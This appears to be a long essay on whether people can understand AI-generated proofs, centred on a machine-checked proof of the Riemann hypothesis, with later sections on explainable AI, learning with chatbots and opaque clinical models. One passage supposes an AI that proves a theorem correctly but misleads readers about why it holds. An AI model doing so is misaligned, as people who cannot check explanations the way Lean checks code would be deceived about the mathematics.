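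Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". People live with many things they don't fully understand, and he calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". If mathematics is valuable partly because it discovers what is true, then a correct result has value no matter who understands it. Mathematicians already build on theorems whose proofs they haven't fully digested, and they can build on a machine-checked proof in the same way.

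DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue almost the opposite in *The Industrialization of Noise*: a proof nobody can read is practically useless, because a machine's verdict on it conveys only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". Mathematicians had already proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and those results were valid whether or not it was true.

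But knowing only whether a statement is true can be very useful. In 1976, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if a general version of the Riemann hypothesis was true. The code released in November proves the version he needed. A programmer can now fully rely on Miller's test without knowing anything about the proof. Nguyen is right about cases like this. He also accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, so he and the medallists disagree less than it seems. He expects people to work out the ideas in AI proofs later, whereas the medallists worry that nobody will.

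Gamburd thinks that people lose their independence too. Anyone with enough patience could follow a proof in Euclid and didn't have to take Euclid's word for it. Gamburd compares a theorem that people accept but can't follow to a medieval article of faith, which ordinary people accepted on the authority of the clergy. Like De Toffoli and Duede, Gamburd makes an exception for results that mathematicians could check but haven't, and compares them to promissory notes.

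The comparison with the clergy doesn't quite fit Lean, because a student can run the checkers herself, whereas a medieval layman couldn't test an article of faith that way. But running them would only give her better reasons for trust.

### Carrying a method to a new problem

The most obvious use of understanding is to apply an idea elsewhere. Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, imagines that a machine had produced a correct but incomprehensible proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover the power of modularity, a deep connection between two kinds of mathematical object that now organises much of number theory. Wiles's proof mattered mainly because it showed them that power.

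*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) calls the gap between a settled truth and a full explanation of it an "understanding debt". The paper argues that the Riemann proof left such a debt because "methods only travel through minds", meaning that nobody can use the proof's idea on the next problem unless someone sees why its long central chain of constructions works.

AI can also carry methods from one problem to another, which weakens that argument. As Gamburd explains, OpenAI's agents built their Navier–Stokes proof on methods that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed by hand for a simpler kind of fluid. If an AI can adapt a human method to a harder problem, it can presumably adapt its own.

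It's less clear whether AI could keep doing this if people stopped producing theories for it to extend. Gamburd describes a test that the number theorist Peter Sarnak proposed in 2025, in which an AI given no outside data or theory must determine whether a deep conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan is true. Sarnak expects the AI to fail, because the known proof depends on theories that people built over many years. If he is right, AI needs people who understand mathematics well enough to make new theories. But he made this prediction before the results of autumn 2026, and an AI might learn to build its own theories.

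In that case, people could have as many new theorems as they liked without understanding why the old ones were true. But they would have to ask the AI about each new case, because they couldn't judge where else a method was likely to work. They would also need to know what the theorems mean. Srivastava calls a result that nobody understands a "sealed box", because a person can't use a theorem without knowing what its conditions mean and when they hold. Miller's test requires only this knowledge, which is much easier to get than an understanding of why the theorem is true.

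### Noticing where a result fails

People can apply a correct theorem to something it doesn't cover. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of a formula that Euler found in 1750. Euler thought that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces was 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the answer is 0 for a picture frame, and 4 for a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it.

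You can see why the formula works by imagining that you remove one face of the cube and stretch the rest flat, like a rubber sheet. You then remove the flattened pieces one at a time, keeping count of the corners, edges and faces. You can't flatten a picture frame this way because it has a hole through the middle. So someone who understands the argument can see, without being warned, that holes are a problem, while someone who only knows the formula might well use it on the frame.

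Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, thinks this kind of understanding matters most when something goes wrong. After a bridge collapses, investigators may find that every calculation was valid. They then have to work out what the engineers' model left out, which is hard for someone who never understood the model.

A capable AI could also help here by warning people that Euler's formula doesn't apply to a frame, and by watching how they use a result and stepping in before they ask. Park replies that no system can be the only judge of its own assumptions. People could get a second AI to check the first, but both might miss the same error, or they might disagree. If they disagreed, someone who understood the matter could examine it herself, while anyone else would have to decide which AI had been more reliable in the past.

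### Choosing the next question

People often find new questions while failing to answer old ones. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with cubes and looked at the differences between them, then at the differences between those differences:

| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
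| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered that if you take the differences between consecutive *n*th powers, then the differences between those, and so on, you always end up with the number 1 × 2 × 3 × … × *n* repeated. For cubes, that is 6. If an AI had told him that the theorem was true, he would have had no reason to look at the differences.

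In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) compares the medallists' worry to the loss of lucky finds in libraries. He recalls that students who went to the shelf for one book often found a better one beside it, until they began to look things up online. But these finds were only a side benefit of going to the library, whereas the medallists think understanding was the purpose of solving problems.

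If AI can produce correct proofs in bulk, good questions may become scarcer than answers. Srivastava thinks people will still have to choose the questions, because deciding what to study is a value judgement with no correct answer. Sometimes nobody can see for years why a result matters. In 1962, William Leavitt described some algebras that break a rule most familiar ones obey. About forty years later, mathematicians recognised them as the simplest members of a large family, and found that they could read off many properties of each member from a simple diagram of points and arrows. Mathematicians could confirm that Leavitt was right without the diagrams, but the diagrams showed why his algebras were worth studying.

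Doğan reasonably asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and stay bad at everything else mathematicians do. An AI might have noticed Leavitt's pattern much sooner, and Srivastava accepts that machines may become very good at proposing definitions. They may also learn to predict which questions people will find interesting. But people's interest in a question usually comes from understanding something about the subject. If nobody understood any number theory, people might still want results they could use in computing, but it's hard to see why they would care about the rest.

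### Teaching others

The medallists describe students and ideas as their profession's most precious resources. They often give a student a problem mainly to develop her skills, not because they need the answer. They fear that AI will break the "human transmission chain" through which mathematicians pass ideas to one another.

Teaching differs from the other uses of understanding because its purpose is to produce more understanding. An AI could replace the teacher, but it couldn't learn for the pupil. Srivastava says nobody can transfer understanding like a file, since each person has to rebuild it in her own mind. So an AI could supply the other benefits to people who understood nothing, but anyone it taught successfully would understand.

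Chess gives some reason for optimism. Computers have been better than the best human players for more than 25 years, but Srivastava notes that more people play than ever, and that they learn from chess programs and practice against them. Similarly, a student can still learn a lot by working on a problem that an AI has already solved.

Park's main worry is that universities and governments will decide that human understanding is no longer worth funding. West Virginia University voted in 2023 to close its master's and doctoral programmes in mathematics to save money. Park estimates that training a mathematician takes ten to fifteen years. It also depends on older mathematicians who can do the training. If people let this expertise disappear and later needed it to check an AI, they couldn't get it back quickly.

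### Is skilled use a kind of understanding?

Someone could object that people who work with AI do gain understanding, though not the kind that explains anything. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), argues that a person has *pragmatic understanding* of a system if she has the skills to use it reliably to achieve her goals and deserves credit for gaining those skills. He distinguishes skills from mere abilities, such as seeing an X-ray, which most people can do and deserve no credit for. A radiologist has learned through practice to see a tumour in an X-ray, so on Stuart's view she understands X-rays even if she can't describe her method.

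Stuart denies that today's AI has pragmatic understanding, because it isn't responsible for what it can do, but he says people who learn to use it can have this understanding. Any laboratory that uses AlphaFold, he says, has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding, shared among the scientists and their instruments. He also argues that grasping an explanation is itself a skill, so even understanding why something happens requires some pragmatic understanding.

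Other philosophers accept that practical understanding exists but consider it irrelevant. Kareem Khalifa gives the example of Jimi, who understands how to play the guitar, and says this understanding is clearly not explanatory. John Bengson takes practical understanding more seriously but thinks it requires an intellectual grasp of a method, including how each step leads to the next. Stuart replies that people often master a technique before anyone can describe its steps, and cites a four-year study of ecologists in which this happened.

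Zagzebski's example of a stop sign raises a different problem. Drivers understand stop signs, but nobody would praise them for it. Stuart answers that understanding a stop sign either takes too little effort to interest philosophers of science or depends on a skill, such as reading, that was once hard to learn. That seems reasonable, although it means that some practical understanding isn't praiseworthy.

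The AlphaFold example is harder to accept. A biologist can change one amino acid, run the program again, and see what shape it predicts, so she can answer some questions about what would happen if things were different. But someone with a calculator can also change 207 to 208 and see that the sum goes up by one, and he may use the calculator very well without understanding addition. Stuart partly allows for this, saying that such skills give people an understanding mainly of the tool, and only indirectly of whatever they use it on. Even if explaining something always takes skill, it doesn't follow that every skill helps to explain something.

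Still, a biologist who has studied thousands of AlphaFold's predictions may begin to see which changes will alter a protein's shape. She might then recognise the same pattern in a protein she has never seen, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list. Asking her what she expects before she runs the program is a good way to find out whether she understands proteins and not just AlphaFold.

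## Can people gain the understanding afterwards, with the AI explaining?

A biologist who learns to anticipate AlphaFold's predictions has to find the pattern herself, because the program predicts a protein's shape without giving reasons. It would be easier to ask an AI why its conclusion is true. Language models can write such an answer for almost anything. The day after Alpöge released the Riemann proof, a first attempt to explain it, written with the help of three language models, was already 164 pages long. But philosophers disagree about whether telling someone something can be enough to give her understanding.

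### Passing on understanding by telling

Hills compares understanding to knowing how to swim. She thinks that explanations can help, as a swimming teacher's advice does, but that the pupil still has to get into the water. She expects someone who understands to handle similar cases, and no explanation can list them all. The fire chief could tell the boy about caravans, but someone might then ask the boy about a boat, which the explanation didn't cover.

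Sliwa thinks understanding is just a matter of knowing enough, so on her view a full enough explanation can provide it. Ordinary conversation seems to support her. If a woman on a platform doesn't understand why the trains have stopped, a guard can tell her that a tree has fallen across the line, and she then understands without needing any practice.

Hills could reply that the woman already knew what a fallen tree does to a railway. She could have worked out that a landslide would do the same, so the guard only had to supply the fact she lacked. Kenneth Boyd argued in 2017 that people can pass on "easy" understanding of this kind, whatever understanding turns out to be. That seems right. It leaves Hills and Sliwa disagreeing mainly about explanations the listener finds hard, which are the ones people will want from a superhuman AI.

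On Sliwa's view, an AI's explanation must be true, and the reader needs good grounds for trusting it. A correct proof doesn't guarantee either of these. Lean checked the code of the Riemann proof, but it can't check an English explanation of which ideas in the code matter most. An AI might prove a theorem and then mislead people about why it holds, perhaps by stressing a step that a better proof wouldn't need.

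On Hills's view, even a perfect explanation leaves the reader with work to do. An AI might still teach her better than a book could, because it can set her new problems, find out where she went wrong and try a different approach. But she would have to solve some of those problems without its help to show that she understood.

### The Riemann proof after certification

Alpöge predicted in his note that people would greatly simplify the argument, perhaps immediately. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewrite made with Claude. McBurnett puts it at about 300,000 lines of Lean, roughly 58 times shorter than the original. Hiroki Fukui, in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, describes a compact edition of 112,827 lines, which six kernels had checked by the next day. Someone who would need sixteen years to read the original could read that edition in 39 days.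 But it is still code, and reading it might not show them what the theorem depends on.

Other people tried to put the argument into words. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote the 164-page draft using Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. A day later it had grown to 265 pages. The guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces this inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University then directed Claude in drafting a shorter, 73-page account. McBurnett reports that this account states precisely which steps it still assumes.

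From these lists of unproved steps, a reader can see which parts of the argument she now has direct reasons to believe and which she believes only because Lean accepted the code.

*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) goes further and presents a proof of about 700 pages that never refers to the Lean code. The proof follows Sernau's shorter arrangement and otherwise relies only on published mathematics. Codex and Claude helped with the drafting, reasoning and auditing. Readers have to check Liu's text themselves, since Lean checked only the code. But they already know that the conclusion is true, so any mistake they find will be in the explanation.

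### What the explanations explain

Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the theorem.

The estimate concerns a weighted count of the primes up to a number *x*. The proof shows that when *x* is large, the count never exceeds the value predicted by a smooth formula by much more than √*x*. The estimate doesn't limit how far the count can fall below the prediction.

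The first of the other steps rules out zeros with a real part greater than 1/2, because any such zero would eventually push the excess well above √*x*. The second uses a symmetry of the zeta function that Riemann already knew, which pairs every nontrivial zero on the right of the critical line with one on the left. Since there are none on the right, there are none on the left, so all the nontrivial zeros must be on the line.

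Anyone who has followed this can say that the Riemann hypothesis is true because the excess never gets much above √*x*. But this explains little. Mathematicians have known for more than a century that the hypothesis is equivalent to limits of this sort on the primes, and they still lacked a reason for the limit.

Liu's introduction outlines the reason. The proof builds a chain of about √*x* steps, each using a *theta lift*, a standard way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. (Claude suggested the length of the chain, according to Fukui.) It then estimates a certain kind of volume in two ways, which gives a lower limit and an upper limit. If we leave out a factor very close to 1, the comparison comes to this:

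*A* − 3*L* ≤ *A* − *mR* + *L* + 2*I*

Here *m* is the number of steps in the chain, *R* is the excess in suitable units, *L* and *I* are error terms, and *A* is a much larger quantity that appears in both limits. *A* cancels, which leaves:

*mR* ≤ 4*L* + 2*I*

So the excess is at most the error terms divided by the number of steps. With about √*x* steps, the excess is at most about 1/√*x* of *x*, or about √*x* in total.

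A reader who follows this outline understands a little of why the hypothesis is true, and can answer some questions about what would happen if things were different. If the chain could have only about *x*^(1/3) steps, the same reasoning would limit the excess to about *x*^(2/3), and would rule out only zeros with a real part above 2/3. She might then wonder why a longer chain can't give an even lower limit. It can't because the zeta function has zeros on the critical line, and they make the excess climb back to about √*x* again and again. Something in the construction must therefore fail when the chain gets much longer than √*x*, but she would need to know much more than this outline to say what.

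*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that draws on Sernau's and Rubinstein's work. It starts from an average of a similar sum over primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, and shows that this average is enough to detect any zero off the line. Holtz also restates the remaining estimate in a simpler form, but states in the abstract, posted on 2 December, that the paper does not derive it. So the paper is shortest and clearest about the part of the proof closest to what mathematicians already understood.

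There are signs that people can use the new part too. On 29 November, Liu and the company Axiom each posted a paper extending the method to zeta functions for large families of number systems. Liu says the two papers use the same strategy but carry it out in substantially different ways. McBurnett notes that Axiom's result is conditional on three published theorems. Applying a method in a new setting is the sort of thing Hills expects of someone who understands it. But Axiom builds mathematical AI, and Liu used AI for the 700-page proof, so it's hard to tell how much of this ability belongs to people.

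Many mathematicians want to understand the proof. Three days after the certification, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, partly to produce a human-readable proof. When the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, on the day of the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years. This was before the rewrite and the long expositions, so he may have been too pessimistic.

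### The quasi-Riemann proof

Number theorists had already made sense of one AI proof much faster. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Under it, the zeros must stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie, but they needn't all be on the middle line. Experts had worked through the argument by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

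The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that any proof would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of those ideas came from Dunn and Radziwiłł, who were among the people studying the proof. Like the woman on the platform, they already understood the ideas, and the AI only had to show them how the ideas fitted together.

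The proof of the full hypothesis draws on a much wider range of mathematics. Torres reports that, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, it uses most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Few people understand all of that, so few could fill the gaps in a short explanation.

Another result from OpenAI's October release, that *Landau–Siegel zeros* don't exist, shows how people and AI can work on an explanation together. These would be zeros, very close to 1, of certain functions related to the zeta function, and mathematicians had tried for decades to rule them out. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported on 5 November that people were competing to find the simplest proof. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant version in conversation with an OpenAI model, and said that he claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened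 the proof to three pages with the help of two models.

Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another version, generally asks an AI for the new ideas or the big picture of an AI paper instead of reading it directly. He then tries to fill in the details himself and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper. Hills would approve, because Kerr is told the idea and then practises using it. But he can do this only because he is already a number theorist. A beginner given the same big picture wouldn't know where to start on the details.

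### Digesting a proof

In a lecture in the summer of 2026, Tao argued that mathematicians should care less about who proves a theorem first and more about what he calls *proof digestion*, which means explaining a proof, refereeing it, publishing it, and finally canonicalizing it. McBurnett quotes him as saying that to canonicalize a result is to give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao thinks this is the most valuable part of the process.

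A school example shows why the right proof matters. You can show that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by adding them one at a time, or by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Both methods are correct, but only the second lets a student add the numbers from 1 to 200 in her head.

The right proof is often short, but shortening a proof doesn't always produce the right one. Sernau's rewrite made the Riemann code much smaller, which helps only if people can find the ideas more easily in what remains. Barreto said he wanted to use more elementary tools, not to save pages, and the proof got shorter as a result.

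Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed". The models tend to dwell on trivialities and rush past the interesting parts, and a reader who doesn't yet understand the proof may not notice which parts the model has rushed. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT are more hopeful. They imagine AI agents turning a vast library of machine-made mathematics into a form that suits people, with mathematicians as interpreters. Models may well get better at explaining proofs, as they have at finding them. But while developers can use Lean to check a model's proof immediately, they have no similar tool for explanations and have to test what people can do after reading them.

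### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Lisa Schut and colleagues ran that kind of test in chess and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, without studying any human games. They looked for ideas in the program that strong human players lacked, then tried to teach these ideas to four top grandmasters.

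The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero clearly preferred one line of play to another, and searched for a pattern in the network's internal activity that separated the better line from the worse. They kept a pattern only if it was teachable and more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong human players. To test whether a pattern was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions involving the same pattern.

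Four grandmasters each tried to find the best moves in a set of puzzle positions. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions and the continuations behind them, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new positions with the same patterns. All four did better than at the start, though some improved much more than others.

This is encouraging, but the study was small, and each player solved only a limited number of puzzles. No comparison group of grandmasters practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to an odd kind of puzzle. The researchers also didn't establish whether the players later used the ideas in their own games.

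If the players did learn something from AlphaZero, they learned it by working through examples, which fits Hills's comparison with practical skill. They could also handle positions they hadn't seen before. It is less clear whether they could have explained their choices. A grandmaster may find the right move because a position looks familiar, yet be unable to say much about why the move works. She would then pass some of Hills's tests and fail others.

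The grandmasters also studied only ideas that had already passed a test of teachability. AlphaZero may have other ideas that nobody could learn. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers might be able to find such a distinction inside a model, switch it on and off, and measure its effect on the model's behaviour without ever being able to say what it means.

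Part of Pierucci and colleagues' argument is mathematical. People can write down only as many descriptions as there are whole numbers, but an idealized model has a larger infinity of possible internal properties, so most of these properties have no description. This alone doesn't show that people can't understand the model, because most possible positions of a thrown ball also have no description, and people understand thrown balls quite well. Pierucci and colleagues accept that experiments are needed to settle whether trained models use any distinctions that people can't grasp.

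An AI might find a proof by thinking in ways nobody can follow and still write it in terms people can learn. Every definition in the Riemann code is finite text in a language that people designed. The code could be too long for anyone to take in, or its ideas too unfamiliar to grasp quickly, but nothing in it depends on a concept that only Claude has.

### Learning from a simplified picture

Most AI systems don't produce proofs. When a lender uses a neural network to refuse someone a loan, the full account of the network's decision is a list of millions of multiplications, and reading it would help nobody. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that people should stop looking for completely true explanations of such decisions and look for whatever helps them understand, which may include models of the network that aren't strictly true. Páez takes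 the idea from Elgin, who thinks false models such as the ideal gas can help people understand the world.

Suppose a bank's network uses hundreds of facts about each applicant. An analyst builds a decision tree that uses only income, existing debts and missed payments, and finds that it gives the same decision as the network on 95 out of 100 applications. Although the tree doesn't work the way the network does, the analyst can now predict most of the network's decisions and say roughly what would change them, which she couldn't do by studying the network's calculations.

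Páez thinks simplified models of this kind are the best way to understand an opaque network as a whole, and that people need such a model even to understand single decisions. Knowing only what the network is for and how well it performs isn't enough. Different people also need different explanations. A doctor or a parole officer doesn't need to become a computer scientist, so a simplified model that suits an engineer may be useless to them. Páez agrees with the complaint that AI researchers too often build explanations for themselves.

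The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to this approach in 2019. She argued that if a simple model always agreed with the network, people could use the simple model instead. If it doesn't always agree, it is wrong about some decisions, and an applicant's might be one of the five in a hundred. The applicant could conclude from the tree that the bank refused her because of her debts when the network actually gave most weight to her postcode.

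The ideal gas model is also inaccurate for real gases, but physicists know when it fails, for example at very high pressure. The analyst may not know which five applications in a hundred her tree will get wrong. Even when the tree predicts the decision correctly, it may do so for the wrong reason. Elgin says a useful falsehood must give people access to a real feature of its subject, and not by accident. The tree meets this requirement only if the analyst has checked that income, debts and missed payments drive the network's decisions, perhaps by changing each in turn and seeing whether the decision changes. With that evidence, Páez seems right that the tree gives her some understanding of the network. Rudin's objection is still strong for the single applicant.

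Understanding a network is also different from understanding what it makes predictions about. The analyst might learn exactly how the network produces its predictions and still not know why some people fail to repay their loans. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to this second kind of understanding is what she calls *link uncertainty*, rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

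She compares two networks whose workings are equally hard to inspect. One classifies photographs of moles and other skin marks to detect cancer. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding of the disease. The other network predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its makers suggested that hormones before birth affect both orientation and the shape of the face, but there was little evidence for this. The network might have been picking up differences in grooming or in how people pose. However accurate it is, it doesn't explain anything about sexual orientation until someone finds out what connects the photographs to orientation.

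Sullivan's point explains why more evidence about the world can sometimes help more than a look inside the network. But Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart argue, against her, that opacity still limits what people can understand. A dermatologist may know that a mole's appearance matters and that the network is accurate, yet not know which features of this mole led to the prediction. So she can't say what the network would have predicted if the mole's edge had been smoother. Sullivan can reply that the dermatologist understands something about how appearance and cancer are related, though this may be little more than she understood before.

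The argument doesn't extend to the Riemann proof, which shows that opacity can be the obstacle to understanding in mathematics. People had carefully checked the formal statement, so by 21 November there was no serious doubt that the code was about the right subject. But nobody could explain most of the proof, because it was too long and its ideas were too hard to find.

### Feeling that you understand

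People who read an explanation and feel that they understand may be mistaken. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked Yale graduate students to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, the students lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, perhaps because people can easily tell whether they remember a name.

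Later in the same experiment, the students read an expert's explanation of each device, and their ratings went up again. They had probably learned something, but the ratings don't show how much, because the students didn't have to write another explanation after reading the expert's. Likewise, if people rate their understanding just after reading an AI's explanation, without having to explain the conclusion themselves, their ratings don't show how much they learned.

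People may feel that they understand something just because they know someone else does. In a 2016 study, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented discoveries, such as a rock that glows. Some heard that scientists had fully explained the discovery, and others that scientists hadn't yet explained it. Nobody heard an explanation, but the first group rated their own understanding higher. The difference disappeared when participants learned that the scientists were keeping the explanation secret. An AI that can explain anything on request might have the same effect on people who never ask it for an explanation.

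The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that scientists could fall for illusions like this. A researcher may think she understands something because her AI model predicts it accurately. She may also think she is exploring every promising hypothesis when she is exploring only those that suit AI tools, or that the tools are neutral when they reflect the outlook of whoever made them. Messeri and Crockett fear a period in which scientists "produce more but understand less". Their paper makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment, and it relies mostly on studies of people who weren't using AI for research. Still, the first mistake is easy to imagine in a laboratory that uses AlphaFold every day.

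In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how people perform without an AI after learning with one. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised maths problems and then took an exam without help. During practice, some had only their usual books and notes, some could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some could use a version that drew on guidance from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

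| Help during practice | Practice scores, compared with books and notes | Exam scores without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48 per cent higher | 17 per cent lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127 per cent higher | About the same |

The students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer. They didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. Those with the hints thought they had done better than the others, though they hadn't.

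GPT-4 got many of the problems wrong, and current models would make far fewer mistakes. That might make the explanations more useful, but it would also make copying the answers more tempting. The exam tested school problems soon after practice, so it can't show what an expert would gain from months of work with a better model. Kerr tries to supply the details himself, which is very different from asking for the answer.

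People don't always overestimate what an AI has taught them. In 2025, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun reported seven experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, in which people learned about a practical subject such as planting a vegetable garden. Some read a summary from a language model, and others followed ordinary web links. The summary readers then wrote shorter and less original advice, even when both groups had seen the same basic facts. They also reported learning less. Perhaps people notice how little they know when they have to advise someone else, much as Rozenblit and Keil's students did when they had to explain how a zip works.

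## Is justified belief enough for responsible reliance?

After an AI explains something, people often understand it less well than they think, so it matters how much they need to understand. A doctor who follows an AI's advice may have excellent reasons to trust it but no idea why it is right. Responsible reliance requires only that a careful person could defend what she does, and doctors have long defended using treatments when nobody could explain how those treatments worked.

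### Lithium and the case for good evidence

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that careful testing matters more in medicine than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium for decades to treat bipolar disorder, and researchers still aren't certain why it works. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of "black boxes", AI systems whose workings their users can't follow, but calls London's point the best objection to this view.

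London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers know enough about loads and materials to explain in advance why a bridge will stand. Doctors rarely know that much about a disease, so they usually learn more from a good trial than from a theory, and plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons once routinely treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they thought taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong. The surgeons could explain their operation fluently, but they only seemed to understand it, and their patients would have done better to trust a trial.

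London concludes that hospitals should use an AI system only for tasks people have tested it on, and should then prefer the most accurate option, even if nobody can explain it. This fits well with computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable process can justify belief in a result that nobody has checked step by step.

Lithium is only partly a black box, though. Doctors know that too much of it is poisonous, that the kidneys remove it, and that dehydration and some common painkillers can raise its level in the blood. They therefore test patients' blood regularly and can say what would probably happen if the dose were higher or the kidneys weaker. By Grimm's standard, they understand quite a lot about lithium, although they can't say why it steadies moods. Someone who uses an AI system may have no comparable knowledge.

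Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, review 34 publications on the question and find no consensus. One critic they quote says that a doctor at least knows her own reasons for prescribing lithium, and would hold back if her patient were very unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can also compare her patient with the people whose records were used to build an AI system. Their reply holds for obvious differences such as age, but she may not know which other differences matter.

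Another critic they quote says that drug trial results carry over to new places better than AI trial results. During its development, one AI system detected diabetic eye disease better than expert ophthalmologists, but in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting spoiled many of the photographs it needed.

London's supporters can answer that people should have tested the system in more places, which doesn't require understanding it. The Epic Sepsis Model supports their case. Hundreds of American hospitals used this model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports that the vendor scored it at 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but that outside researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays got 0.63. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised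 alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital stays. The researchers found these problems by comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients, and didn't need to know how it worked.

### The asthma rule

Tests of this kind can miss a fault that appears only when people act on a system's predictions. In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks were the most accurate, scoring 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for a standard statistical method.

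A less accurate model consisted of rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home, where they would have been in much greater danger.

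The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it but couldn't tell what else might need correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also got prompt treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy was protective. So the researchers decided not to use the networks on patients. Their caution seems justified. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 patients' records, it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, but also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect that early or aggressive treatment explains these patterns too.

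Ordinary testing wouldn't have exposed the flaw in the asthma rule. Researchers normally hold back some of their records and check whether a model can predict the outcomes in them. But hospitals had sent the asthmatic patients in those records to intensive care too, so the rule would have improved the model's score. The rule would have failed only after hospitals relied on it and stopped giving the care that had made it true.

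London replies that the model's predictions were correct, but for a different question: who is likely to die given the usual treatment. He thinks people should test a system on the decision they want it to help with. That is good advice, but here it would have meant a clinical trial in which the model helped decide whom to send home. The researchers were planning such a trial, and they foresaw the danger because they could read the rule and knew how hospitals treat asthma. A trial might also have revealed the mistake, but only by harming patients.

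People don't always have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read. Caruana and colleagues' readable model scored 0.857 on the pneumonia records, slightly higher than two opaque methods, which scored 0.846 and 0.849. Readable models may be less accurate than opaque ones on harder tasks, such as interpreting scans.

### Four hospital systems that got worse

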